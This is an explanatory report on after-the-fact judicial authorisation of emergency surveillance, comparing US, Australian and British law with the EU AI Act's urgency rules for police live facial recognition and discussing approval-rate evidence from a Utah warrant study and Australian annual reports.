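# After-the-fact judicial authorisation of surveillance and its record as a check on AI

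## How after-the-fact authorisation works

After-the-fact authorisation lets police or intelligence officers start surveillance in an emergency, but requires them to ask a judge or another independent body for approval after it has begun. The United States has had such a rule for wiretaps since 1968. In 2024 the European Union included one in its AI Act for police use of live facial recognition.

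An invented case under Australia's *Surveillance Devices Act 2004* shows the order of events. Detectives investigating a man for threats learn at eleven at night that he has a gun and is driving to find a former business partner. One of them phones a senior officer to ask for a tracking device on the man's car. The officer approves this and records the detective's name, the time and the kind of authorisation. The device runs all night. In the morning the agency sends a judge an affidavit (a sworn written statement) setting out its grounds, and the judge reads it that afternoon. By then the police know where the man went, and they may have arrested him.

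With more time, the detectives would have needed a warrant before they started surveillance. This advance approval by a judge or independent body is called prior authorisation. The legal procedure that let them start without it is called the emergency route.

### Why approval normally comes first

The classic American argument for requiring authorisation beforehand comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a recorder to the outside of a Los Angeles telephone booth from which Charles Katz phoned betting information to Miami and Boston. They had watched him beforehand, knew that he came at about the same time each morning, and recorded only then, making six recordings of about three minutes each. The Court accepted that a judge could have authorised all of this, but it reversed the conviction because the agents had set the limits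 themselves, without a judge. Quoting an earlier decision, the Court said that justification after the event was "too likely to be subtly influenced by the familiar shortcomings of hindsight judgment".

Some situations, however, are too urgent to wait for a judge. The *Katz* opinion left room for a few narrow exceptions, though the justices doubted that electronic surveillance would be a realistic option in a true emergency. Congress evidently disagreed. Six months later it passed a wiretap law, codified as *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, with an emergency clause for conspiracies involving national security or organised crime. It did not add immediate danger of death or serious injury until 1984. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the head of a security service may authorise surveillance for up to 72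 hours where going to a judge would lose "precious time", so long as a review follows.

Experiments on whether hindsight biases judges have had mixed results. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, gave hypothetical cases to 900 American judges. Some had to decide in advance whether there was probable cause, the factual basis that American law demands for a search. Others decided afterwards, knowing what the search had found. The two groups ruled much alike, although knowing the outcome distorted the judges' estimates of how likely it had been. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, however, reports an experiment on negligence in which knowing the outcome did bias judges' rulings in a criminal case. Neither experiment put judges in the position of a reviewer who must approve or refuse an emergency measure that is still running.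 On this evidence hindsight bias is a real risk but perhaps not the main one, since even an unbiased reviewer who refuses approval the next day cannot prevent the first night's intrusion.

### The parts of an emergency route

Some emergency routes define an emergency much more tightly than others. Under the Australian Act, an officer must reasonably suspect an imminent risk of serious violence or substantial property damage, and must also suspect that the device is immediately necessary and that applying for a warrant is not practicable. Separate grounds cover the recovery of a child under a recovery order and the loss of evidence about drug trafficking, espionage and certain other offences. The American wiretap law also has a closed list, but its organised-crime ground requires no danger to anybody, only that the interception has to begin before officers could get an order "with due diligence".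 The EU AI Act's wording is stricter. Under Recital 35, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, urgency means that getting approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible".

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the use of surveillance powers, reported that ministers approved 341 urgent warrants in 2017. The reasons included an imminent threat to life and a large drug handover expected within 24 hours.

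Someone inside the agency must then approve the request. In Australia this is a senior officer, who can be asked by phone. The written record need only include the applicant's name, the date and time, and the nature of the authorisation. The reasons come later, in the affidavit for the judge. This looks like a weakness, because whoever drafts the affidavit may already know what the device picked up, and reasons written down at the time would be harder to improve afterwards. In the United States, however, an officer specially designated by the Attorney General or a state's chief prosecutor can make the decision alone.

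Some laws set a deadline for officers to request approval, and others set one for the reviewing body to give it. Australian agencies have 48 hours to apply, and the Act sets no deadline for the judge's decision. American wiretap law likewise requires only an application within 48 hours, so an interception can continue while the request is pending. Another American provision, *18 USC 3125*, covers devices that log the numbers a phone calls and the numbers that call it. It requires the logging to stop unless a court issues an order within 48 hours. The D.C. Code, the local law of the American capital, requires officers to begin a wiretap application within twelve hours and complete it within 72.

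In Britain, the deadline applies to the reviewer. Under the section of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* headed *Approval of warrants issued in urgent cases*, as it stood in 2018, a Judicial Commissioner had until the end of the third working day after an urgent warrant was issued to decide whether to approve it. A warrant issued on a Friday evening could therefore run until the following Wednesday without an independent decision. The AI Act sets a shorter limit of 24 hours for facial recognition, but only for requesting authorisation.

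The reviewing body is the judge, commissioner or independent committee that decides on the request. In Australia it is a judge or, in most cases, a member of an administrative tribunal, and either may refuse to consider an application until the agency supplies all the information they want. In Britain, Judicial Commissioners give the second approval in what IPCO calls the "double-lock", in which a minister's decision on the most intrusive warrants takes effect only once a commissioner agrees. In urgent cases, the surveillance starts with only the minister's approval.

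Each reviewing body also applies a legal test. The Australian judge must be satisfied that there were reasonable grounds to suspect a risk, that the device may have helped to reduce it, and that applying for a warrant was impracticable at the time. The judge must first consider what other methods the police could have used and how much a delay would have endangered the person or property. An American judge applies the ordinary wiretap test, which includes probable cause that a listed crime is involved and that the tap will capture communications about it. Normal investigative methods must also have failed, or appear unlikely to work or too dangerous.

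Laws differ most in what they require when the reviewing body refuses approval, such as stopping the surveillance, deleting data or notifying the person. In the United States, the interception ends and its contents are treated as unlawfully obtained. The judge must ensure that the person named in the application is notified within ninety days, unless the government shows good cause for delay. The same consequences follow if the interception ends without an order having been issued. In Britain, a refused warrant ceases to have effect and cannot be renewed, but the refusal does not make unlawful what officers had already done under it. An Australian judge may order the surveillance to stop and direct how the agency handles the information, but may not order the information destroyed.

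The AI Act calls for deletion, whereas American law forbids destroying recordings without a judge's order and requires their custodians to keep them for ten years. Deletion protects the people under surveillance from further use of the data, but it can also remove the best evidence of what the police did. Keeping the recordings preserves that evidence for anyone who wants to challenge the surveillance.

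### Two questions for the reviewer

Approving surveillance after the fact involves deciding both whether the facts justified surveillance of this person and whether they justified starting without approval. The two answers can be very different. In *Katz*, the agents had ample grounds to suspect the man, but because he kept to a morning routine, they also had ample time to see a judge.

Under the Australian Act, the judge decides both questions and can answer them differently. A judge who finds that the situation did not warrant the emergency authorisation, but that surveillance is justified now, can refuse to approve the authorisation and still issue a warrant for future surveillance. The American wiretap law makes an emergency a condition for starting, but does not include it in the findings it lists for the judge who receives the application. Review was narrowest under the Russian law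 that the European Court of Human Rights examined in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*. Officers had to inform a judge within 24 hours of an urgent start and stop at 48 hours if they had no approval. The judge could decide only whether the surveillance should continue past that point, not whether officers had been right to use the urgent route.

If the judge does not ask whether the case was urgent, an agency with solid suspicions loses nothing by taking the emergency route every time, and can seek prior authorisation only when convenient. Failing to ask about the grounds for suspicion is worse for the individual, because a real emergency could then be used to justify surveillance of somebody whom the police had little reason to suspect.

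The reviewer works from the applicant's file. Orin Kerr, an American legal scholar, points out that warrant affidavits give the officer's reasons for suspicion, generally leave out the steps that turned up nothing, and always leave out the steps the police never took. These omissions make it hard to assess whether the case was too urgent to wait for approval. To decide whether detectives could have reached a judge at eleven at night, the reviewer needs to know whether anyone tried, and usually only the agency knows that.

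### What changes when the tool is an AI system

The AI Act calls the technology real-time remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance as they pass, for example by live facial recognition. The Act's definition, which *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (2024) quotes, is based on comparing a person's biometric data with a reference database, without the person's active involvement. In live facial recognition, that database is the watchlist of faces that the system compares with those of passers-by. Searching recorded footage later is a separate category. *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (2024), written shortly before the final text appeared, describes real-time use as banned with exceptions and later use as subject to legal obligations.

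An emergency wiretap reaches one suspect and the people who talk to that suspect, but facial recognition cameras in a busy square can process thousands of faces before a judge reviews the case, and nearly all of them belong to people whom nobody suspects of anything. The system's results depend on how similar two faces must be to count as a match, whose photographs are on the watchlist and how old those photographs are, all of which the police or the vendor decided earlier. An affidavit modelled on a wiretap application has no obvious place for this information, so a judge could find the emergency genuine without knowing how many false matches to expect. An alert can also lead to a stop and an arrest within minutes, before any review. Leads, identifications, arrests and further data obtained by using the original surveillance are called derived material, and an order to delete the camera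 data the next day does not reverse an arrest.

### The evidence, and its blind spots

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether after-the-fact authorisation restrains the people who use it: approval rates, compliance audits and documented abuses.

An approval rate is the share of submitted requests that the reviewing body grants. It leaves out unsubmitted uses, which are emergency uses for which officers never requested the required approval. If officers use the emergency route 110 times, submit 100 requests and get 98 approvals, the approval rate is 98 percent. It would still be 98 percent if they had used the route a thousand times with the same number of requests and approvals. Congress anticipated this problem for phone-logging devices. Under *18 USC 3125*, knowingly using one in an emergency without applying for an order is itself a violation.

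A high approval rate is also hard to interpret, even when it covers every request, because agencies may be submitting only strong cases or reviewers may be approving whatever they receive. The Russian figures before the European Court became informative only when read with the courts' own notes on their practice, which showed judges rejecting interception requests for formal defects, such as the wrong signature, without checking whether there was reasonable suspicion. Reading the files can also reveal poor review. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), a study of warrants in Utah, did this and found approved cases in which review had clearly failed.

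In a compliance audit, an inspector general, ombudsman or commissioner inspects records to see whether officials followed the rules. Audits can catch uses that were never submitted for approval, so they complement approval rates. But an auditor relies on the agency having recorded the use. If an officer made a phone call and wrote nothing down, the auditor needs an outside trace, such as a log from the phone company or the surveillance system. Audits also tend to catch procedural faults, such as a late form, more easily than weak grounds for suspicion that are properly written up.

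Documented abuses come to light through court cases, leaks and official inquiries. Unlike the other two, they give details of what somebody did, to whom, and what came of it. But they are a poor guide to how often abuse happens, because most people under secret surveillance never learn of it and so never complain or sue. A country with few known abuses may simply have weak notification rules.

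## The EU AI Act: facial recognition first, permission within a day

The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for three purposes, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the approval can come later. These rules, set out in Article 5, have applied since 2 February 2025. The procedure is so new that we can learn more about it from its wording than from its record.

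The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published the same month, contain the longest official interpretation of that wording. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, notes in its guide *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are non-binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A ban with three exceptions

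Police may use live facial recognition to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons. They may use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to locate or identify a suspect if the offence is one of the sixteen in the Act's Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Annex II includes terrorism, murder and rape, but also drug trafficking, sabotage and environmental crime.

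Even for these purposes, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, and must limit the search to the time and area strictly necessary. The Commission accepts a live search when there are concrete signs that a kidnapper is moving a child by car, provided police define its area and duration. It does not accept using a camera van outside a football stadium to compare the crowd with a general watchlist of wanted people, because nothing links the people on the list to the match. It also rules out a weekend search for a neighbourhood burglar, because the offence is not in Annex II.

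Lawyers disagree about how much police must know beforehand. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) that police can only "confirm" an identity they already know, and cites the law professor Douwe Korff in support. The Commission reads the word more loosely, so that if police have information that a terrorist group will attack at a certain time and place but don't know which member will carry it out, they may compare the crowd with the faces of all the group's known members. The looser reading matters most in emergencies, when police often have the least information.

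Under Article 5, police may use live facial recognition only if their member state has passed a national law allowing it. That law can be narrower than Article 5 but not wider. Without such a law the ban is complete, and police cannot use the emergency route either.

The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, or private uses such as a shopping mall looking for shoplifters on its own account. EDRi also complains that governments can escape it by invoking national security. Police do not need authorisation to install cameras capable of recognising faces, so they can equip a railway station years ahead and only have to switch the function on in an emergency.

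### Starting before anyone has approved

Ordinarily, police must send a reasoned request to a judge, or to an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding, and get authorisation before they start. Article 5(3) lets them start without it in a "duly justified situation of urgency", provided that they request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. Under Recital 35, they must also keep the use to the absolute minimum and explain why they could not ask earlier.

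One of the Commission's examples is a main railway station with suitable cameras, where police learn that a terrorist will arrive by train. Suppose it is Saturday afternoon, the train is twenty minutes away and no judge can answer in time. At 14:00 the police switch on the system, which starts comparing every face on the concourse with the watchlist. On the Commission's reading, the first comparison starts the 24 hours. At 14:25 the system flags a man, and officers check the match and stop him. By 15:00 the system is off. The police have until 14:00 on Sunday to send their request. Because the deployment was so short, there will be no surveillance left to stop when the reviewing body reads the request, and its decision will mainly settle what happens to the data.

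Longer deployments raise a different problem, because Article 5 sets no deadline for deciding the request. The Commission says national law may set one. If a state doesn't, police could search a city centre for a missing person for a week while the request is pending, although they would still be limited to what is strictly necessary.

Under Recital 35, a case is urgent if police could not have obtained approval before starting, which depends partly on when the reviewing body is available. If a judge is on call day and night and answers within an hour, only cases that cannot wait an hour qualify, but if nobody answers between Friday evening and Monday morning, many weekend cases will. Article 5 does not require states to keep a reviewer on call, so a government can make more cases count as urgent by understaffing the ordinary approval process. The test also does not require danger to life,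 so it might well cover a drug-trafficking suspect who is due to walk through an airport in half an hour.

The reviewing body can approve the use only if it is satisfied, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate for one of the three purposes. It must also find that the use stays within strict limits of time, area and persons, and weigh the harm that police expect without the system against the effects on everyone's rights. Urgency is not among these conditions. A court could still hold that approval requires a real emergency, since urgency is a condition for starting without authorisation. But a reviewing body could also check only necessity and proportionality, which would leave routine use of the emergency route unchecked. National laws could settle this, because the Commission expects that they can specify the grounds for refusal.

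The reviewing body must also be independent of the police. The Commission relies on *HK v Prokuratuur*, a 2021 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a public prosecutor who had taken part in the investigation was not neutral enough. The Commission considers that the same reasoning would rule out prosecutors and investigating judges who supervise the police work under review.

An independent reviewer still needs to know how the system works. The Commission suggests that national law could require police to state the system's accuracy, the similarity threshold for a match and the databases behind the watchlist, and could let the reviewing body audit these details before or after the system is used. Article 5 does not require a request to contain any of these details.

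### What police must delete after a refusal

If the reviewing body refuses, police must stop at once and delete all the data, including the results and outputs. The Commission interprets this to cover the images, the templates (numerical descriptions that the software computes from faces), the metadata, the results of comparisons and any watchlist that police built specifically for the search. Under this interpretation, police may keep a database that they hold lawfully for other purposes. Recital 35 exempts input that police acquired legally under another law. If the police challenge the refusal, a trustee may hold the data until the final decision.

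These duties cover the system's own data but not most material derived from it. For example, Article 5 has no rule on whether police may use contacts they found on a phone the man at the station was carrying. If the reviewing body refuses approval, Article 5 does not require police to release him, or to tell him or anyone else the cameras scanned about the refusal. Even with approval, police may not make a decision solely because of the system's output if it has an adverse legal effect on a person. The Commission's example of a breach is arresting and imprisoning somebody on a match without further checks.

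The duty to delete may even reach the system's logs. The Commission expects police to show the logs to the reviewing body, because they record when the comparisons began and so whether the request came in time. But the Commission also lists metadata and technical processing data among the data police must delete after a refusal. Unless national law keeps the logs separate, an auditor a year later could find the least evidence about the uses that a reviewer rejected.

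Article 5(3) requires data to be deleted if a request for authorisation is rejected, but does not specify what happens if police never submit one. Failing to submit a request breaches the condition that allowed police to start, so the ban applies, but no reviewing body has the case and can order anything. People who were scanned can complain to the authority that enforces the Act or go to a national court, if they find out.

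### Paperwork before and after each use

Before using a system, police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. This describes the system, the sources of its watchlist, the people it will affect, its accuracy and the arrangements for human checks. Police write it once, in general terms, and put the circumstances of each case into the authorisation request. In an emergency, the adopted text of Article 5(2) lets police postpone registering the system but not the assessment, so a force that has not prepared one in advance cannot lawfully use the emergency procedure. EDRi's guide, by contrast, states that police can skip the assessment in an emergency.

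Registration means entering the system in an EU database, but not each use of it. The Commission suggests that registering within 24 hours might be reasonable after police have used a system to find a gunman. The entry goes into a non-public section. The legal scholars Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas object in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that only the Commission and national supervisors can see it.

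After each use, whether or not a judge has approved it, police must also notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. These notices offer an independent way to find uses that police never submitted for approval. An authority that had received notice of forty uses but only thirty-six authorisation decisions could ask about the other four. But police supply the notices themselves, and officers who did not request approval may not send a notice either.

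The two authorities report to the Commission every year on a template that must include the number of authorisation decisions and their results. The Commission publishes an annual report from the combined figures. Article 5 does not require the template to separate emergency starts from ordinary requests. Unless the Commission adds that distinction, the published approval rate will mix cases in which the reviewer could still prevent the surveillance with cases in which it was already over. The reports leave out sensitive operational data, which the Commission says could include the locations and the cameras. Only the data protection authorities have to report for February to August 2025, because states did not need to appoint market surveillance authorities until August.

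### Recorded footage and unassessed systems

The Act allows late approval in two other situations. The first is a search of recorded footage for a person suspected or convicted of an offence. Under Article 26(10), police must request authorisation beforehand or "without undue delay and no later than 48 hours". Giannini and Tas point out that the later option does not depend on urgency, so police may use it routinely. The lack of an urgency requirement is odd, because a recording will usually still be available the next day, while a delayed live search may miss the person.

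Article 26(10) also exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect from authorisation, if police rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This would seem to cover officers who want to find out a robber's name from a clear shop-camera picture, but not officers who already know his name and want to trace his movements through last month's footage.

Under Article 26(10), the reviewing body may be a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to challenge in court. The provision does not repeat Article 5's requirement that the authority be independent. If the reviewing body refuses permission, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. Article 26(10) also bans untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person.

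These looser rules make the boundary between live and recorded searches important. The Commission treats a search as recorded once enough time has passed that the person has probably moved on. Scanning people as they enter a concert is live identification, while running the same footage through the software afterwards to find someone who caused an incident is a recorded search.

The other situation concerns high-risk AI systems that have not yet passed a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's technical requirements and is normally needed before they go into service. Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to let a system into service temporarily before the assessment is complete. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 46(2) allows police and civil protection authorities to put a system into service without this permission in an urgent case, either for exceptional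 reasons of public security or because of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety. They must request permission during or after the use, without undue delay, but there is no limit in hours. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results and outputs.

Police who used an unassessed system for an urgent live search would therefore need two approvals afterwards, one for the search and one for the software. If a judge found the search justified but the market surveillance authority found the software unfit, the police would have to discard the results.

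| | Live search, Article 5(3) | Recorded footage, Article 26(10) | Unassessed system, Article 46(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Each use | Search for a suspect or convicted person | Putting the system into service |
| Reviewing body | Judge or independent administrative authority | Judge or administrative authority subject to judicial review | Market surveillance authority |
| When police may start first | Justified urgency | In any case | Urgent public security reasons, or imminent threat to life or safety |
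| Deadline for the request | 24 hours | 48 hours | No fixed number of hours |
| Deadline for the decision | None | None | None |
| Consequence of refusal | Stop; delete data, results and outputs | Stop; delete linked personal data | Stop; discard results and outputs |
| Starting date | 2 February 2025, where national law allows live use | 2 December 2027, or as late as 2 August 2030 for existing systems | 2 August 2026, with little effect before December 2027 |

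### Which duties apply in December 2026

Several of these dates come from the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU that amended the AI Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the regulation took effect on 27 July. It added bans on AI-generated sexual images to Article 5 but did not change the rules on live facial recognition. National authorities have been able to impose penalties for breaches of those rules since August 2025.

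The omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, due to start in August 2026, because legislators said technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For police biometric systems, those rules, including Article 26, now apply from 2 December 2027. Public authorities that already use such a system may have until 2 August 2030, unless its design changes significantly before then. Until 2 December 2027, the AI Act does not require police to seek approval for searching recorded footage. They remain subject to national law and to the EU's data protection directive for police, which permits biometric identification only where strictly necessary.

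The postponement also weakens the rules on live facial recognition, although their text has not changed. The postponed part includes the duty to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which would help a reviewer check whether police met the 24-hour deadline. It also includes the rule that two competent people must separately confirm a match before police act on it. A state that allows live use before these requirements apply can put both into its national law.

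Police must still complete the impact assessment, because Article 5(2) makes it a condition of live use. But Article 27, which sets out the details, is among the postponed rules. In 2025 the Commission told police to follow Article 27 in the meantime, and expected the interim period to end in August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that the Commission had still not published the template for these assessments.

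Article 46 was not postponed. It applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the provisions that classify police systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so for now Article 46(2) has almost nothing to exempt the police from.

### National laws and a first reported decision

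When EDRi published its guide in May 2024, no EU country had explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public. Seven months later, Giannini and Tas reported that many states, including Italy and the Netherlands, lacked specific legislation even on how police process biometric data. A state that passes a law allowing live facial recognition must notify the Commission within 30 days. The Commission has committed to publishing the national laws online, which should show whether a country's police can use the technology in an emergency before getting authorisation, and on what terms. It has also warned that courts might decline to enforce a law that a state had not notified to it.

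EU treaty protocols, cited in Recitals 40 and 41 of the Act, exempt Denmark from the rules on police use of live and recorded identification. They exempt Ireland from the same rules where it has stayed out of the EU's related rules on police and judicial cooperation. The 24-hour limit therefore does not bind Danish police, who answer to Danish law on the matter.

National laws are likely to differ. Giannini and Tas note that the offences in Annex II have no common European definition. Only some countries define rape by the absence of consent, and Italy has not made the crimes tried by the International Criminal Court part of its own criminal law. The same urgent deployment could therefore be lawful in one state and banned in another. States may also choose different reviewing bodies, decision deadlines and sanctions.

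About a year after the ban began, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5's prohibitions. That is weak evidence of compliance, because enforcement powers are spread across many national bodies, some of which were new.

Ondřej Preuss, a Czech lawyer, reported a first decision on biometric identification in *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice* (2026). By his account, the deciding body relied on Recital 35 and considered whether the place was publicly accessible, how tightly the use was limited in area and time, whether less invasive means would do, and what safeguards existed. The article names no court, country, date or case number, and does not report whether the body authorised the use. It also attributes to Recital 35 a general duty to weigh the circumstances and the effect on rights, but the recital deals with authorisation,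 urgency and deletion. It is therefore uncertain what the decision was, and there is no sign that it concerned an emergency use begun before authorisation.

### The dispute over the urgency clause

The case for letting police start before they have permission is that live identification has to be running when the person walks past a camera. A wiretap that starts an hour late can still catch the next call, but if police spend that hour drafting a request, a kidnapped child may have left the area the cameras cover. Defenders of the clause can also point to the safeguards around it, including the limit to three purposes, the prior impact assessment and the deletion of the data if permission is refused. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the emergency exception as extremely limited and the overlapping conditions as deliberate.

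This argument supports starting before a judge has read a full written request, but it gives less support for starting before any independent person has heard about the case. A judge on call could give a provisional answer by telephone within minutes, and the Act could have required police to try to get one. Those minutes may be too long to wait when a gunman is still shooting, but probably not in most searches for a suspect or a missing adult.

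EDRi wants national parliaments to leave out the urgency clause. It also wants them to accept only judges as reviewers, partly because the administrative authority that approves the use could be a police body in some countries. The Commission's insistence on independence largely meets that objection for live searches, but the objection has more force for recorded footage, where the Act does not require independence. EDRi also objects that the supervisory authorities learn of a use only afterwards, without the sensitive operational details, and that the public will see only combined figures.

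Before member states approved the final text, the Austrian government called the exceptions as a whole "too far-reaching". Giannini and Tas worry about cases in which police expect an attack but do not know who will carry it out. Police could then put people who are not formally suspects on a watchlist merely because somebody has "targeted" them, a word that the Act does not define. Under the urgency clause, the police draw up the watchlist in a hurry, and the reviewing body sees it only after the system has compared a crowd with it.

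EDRi's more basic objection is that no procedure makes it acceptable to scan everyone in a public place. If that is right, prior authorisation would not solve the problem either, and only a complete ban would. States are free to adopt one. Article 5(5) also allows stricter national laws, so a state that accepts some live use could permit live searches for all three purposes but require approval in advance every time, or let police start before approval only when there is an imminent threat to life.

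## What approval rates show: warrants in Utah and Australia

The benefit of requiring approval in advance depends on how carefully judges examine the requests. The best evidence comes from the American state of Utah, where police submit almost all their search warrant applications electronically. *Unwarranted Warrants?*, by Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley, covers 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers made to nearly 120 judges and magistrates between March 2017 and January 2020.

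All of these requests were for prior authorisation, so they give a baseline for after-the-fact review. If judges rarely refuse a search that has not happened yet, a low refusal rate for emergency surveillance does not prove that the delay has weakened the review.

### Three minutes per warrant

A Utah officer chooses a template, enters the facts and submits the affidavit. The system alerts the judge on call, who may also be handling arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions that week. The system records to the second when the judge opens the application and when the judge decides. Most states don't record the opening time, so a researcher there could not tell whether a judge who decided after an hour had spent that hour reading the application or had only just opened it.

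Judges approved over 93 percent of applications at first submission and over 98 percent in the end. These figures exclude applications that officers withdrew. Maximo Langer, who reviewed the study for the online journal Jotwell, points out that the rates fall to about 90 and 97 percent if withdrawals count as failures. Officers can correct a failed application and resubmit it, and one officer's application was submitted seventeen times. About seven in ten of the applications that failed at first later succeeded.

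The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and judges approved one application in ten within a minute. Refusals took longer, with a median of almost seven minutes, even though a judge can in principle stop reading as soon as one requirement is missing. The researchers infer that judges open a file expecting to approve it and slow down only when something looks wrong. Electronic filing does not seem to explain the short reviews, since a 1985 study by Richard Van Duizend and others, cited in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, found a median of two minutes and twelve seconds in the 84 warrant proceedings it observed.

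Three minutes may be enough to review some files. The median approved affidavit has 979 words, of which the researchers' software classed 465 as facts about the case. At the average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute, the whole document takes about four minutes to read and the facts take two. A judge who skipped the standard wording and the officer's career history could read the facts of a typical file and have about a minute left to decide and issue the warrant.

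The better evidence of skimming is that judges took hardly any longer to review long affidavits than short ones. The correlation between length and review time was only 0.069. After the researchers controlled for the judge's background, the district and the type of crime, judges spent about one more minute for every 600 extra words, which is roughly the speed at which people scan a text for particular words. They conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. Short, nearly identical requests for blood tests from suspected drunk drivers made up about a fifth of approvals, but removing them raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds.

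Approval rates also varied widely between judges. Some approved nearly everything, while others in the same state approved less than 80 percent, and rates within a single district could differ by fifteen or twenty points. Judges with law degrees were less likely to approve applications. So were former prosecutors, which surprised the researchers. Police officers said in interviews that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on shift. If they did this mainly with weak applications, strict judges refused more applications despite receiving stronger ones, so the real difference in strictness would be larger than the measured one. The researchers had to work out from shift patterns which judge had refused an application, and could not do so in two of Utah's eight judicial districts.

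### What was in the approved files

The researchers also read 231 approved files chosen at random. As they expected, most approvals were justified, but several had little or no factual basis. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA samples from two suspects, without any facts connecting DNA to the case. In another, an internet address linked a household to child abuse images, and the judge allowed a search of everyone who lived there.

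They then read forty files that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time search, on an affidavit with nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Another took 39 seconds to approve a request to search a phone. The officer had filled in the form wrongly, so the warrant named no owner and described only a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The mistake was probably harmless, but the warrant technically allowed police to seize any phone that fitted the description.

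These readings show that judges approve some bad applications, but the researchers did not calculate an error rate. The researchers also have no standard for how many applications judges should refuse, though they think strong applications and careless review both contribute to the high approval rate. Utah's court administration does not keep refused or withdrawn affidavits, so nobody can check whether judges refused the right ones.

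The Utah judiciary disputes the findings. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026), it said it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the researchers chose not to make its suggested corrections. According to its own data, reviews took about twelve minutes on average.

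That average is compatible with a median of three minutes. A few very long reviews, some of them probably files that a judge opened and forgot, raise the average but not the median. The researchers' own average is nine minutes without seventeen reviews that lasted more than sixty hours, and almost 23 minutes with them. The judiciary gave no median. A more serious objection would be that the review times were recorded incorrectly. Some judges reported that the software had thrown them out mid-review, which might have restarted the timer. The researchers found no sign of this, but concede that their data would probably not reveal it.

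### Three agencies with the same approval rate

We can learn little from an approval rate alone, as an invented example shows. Agencies A, B and C each plan 200 uses of a surveillance tool, 40 of which are unjustified.

Suppose two agencies each propose 200 uses of surveillance, 40 of them unjustified. Agency A's strict legal department stops 38 of the unjustified uses, so the agency files 162 requests, and the judge refuses the two bad ones. Agency B files all 200 requests, and its judge, who skims them, also refuses two bad ones. Both approval rates are about 99 percent, although B's judge has approved 38 unjustified uses and A's judge has approved none.

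Agency C has an emergency route and starts all 200 uses before asking anyone. Its lawyers then read the files and don't submit the 38 that would embarrass the agency. Its judge receives the same 162 requests as A's judge and refuses the same two.

| | Agency A | Agency B | Agency C |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agency asks | Before starting | Before starting | After starting |
| Planned uses | 200 | 200 | 200 |
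| Unjustified uses among them | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Requests filed | 162 | 200 | 162 |
| Requests refused | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Approval rate | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |
| Unjustified uses approved | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| Unjustified uses carried out | 0 | 38 | 40 |

C has the worst record of the three, although its judge made no mistakes. An agency that needs approval before it searches usually does not search if it decides not to file a request, but one that starts in an emergency may already have searched by then, and no judge will review that search. C's approval rate leaves out these unsubmitted searches, as A's and B's would if they had any.

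To tell A from B, someone has to read the files, as the Utah researchers did, or compare judges who receive similar work. Neither method would expose C, because both start from requests that reached a judge. Exposing C takes a compliance audit. The high approval rate of the US foreign intelligence court is just as ambiguous.

### Australia's small numbers

Australia publishes yearly figures for the *Surveillance Devices Act 2004*, the law behind the tracked-car example. The most recent are in the Department of Home Affairs' *Surveillance Devices Act 2004 Annual Report 2024–25*. The table also includes earlier years from the 2023–24 and 2018–19 reports.

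| Year to 30 June | Applications decided | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 746 | 6 | 99.2% |
| 2023 | 683 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 2024 | 648 | 12 | 98.1% |
| 2025 | 743 | 0 | 100% |

All twelve refusals in 2023–24 concerned the Australian Federal Police. In eleven, the reviewer considered the intrusion too great for the evidence it was likely to produce. In the other, a tribunal member found too weak a link between the offence and the grounds for the warrant. These judgments about substance show that reviewers sometimes weigh the intrusion seriously.

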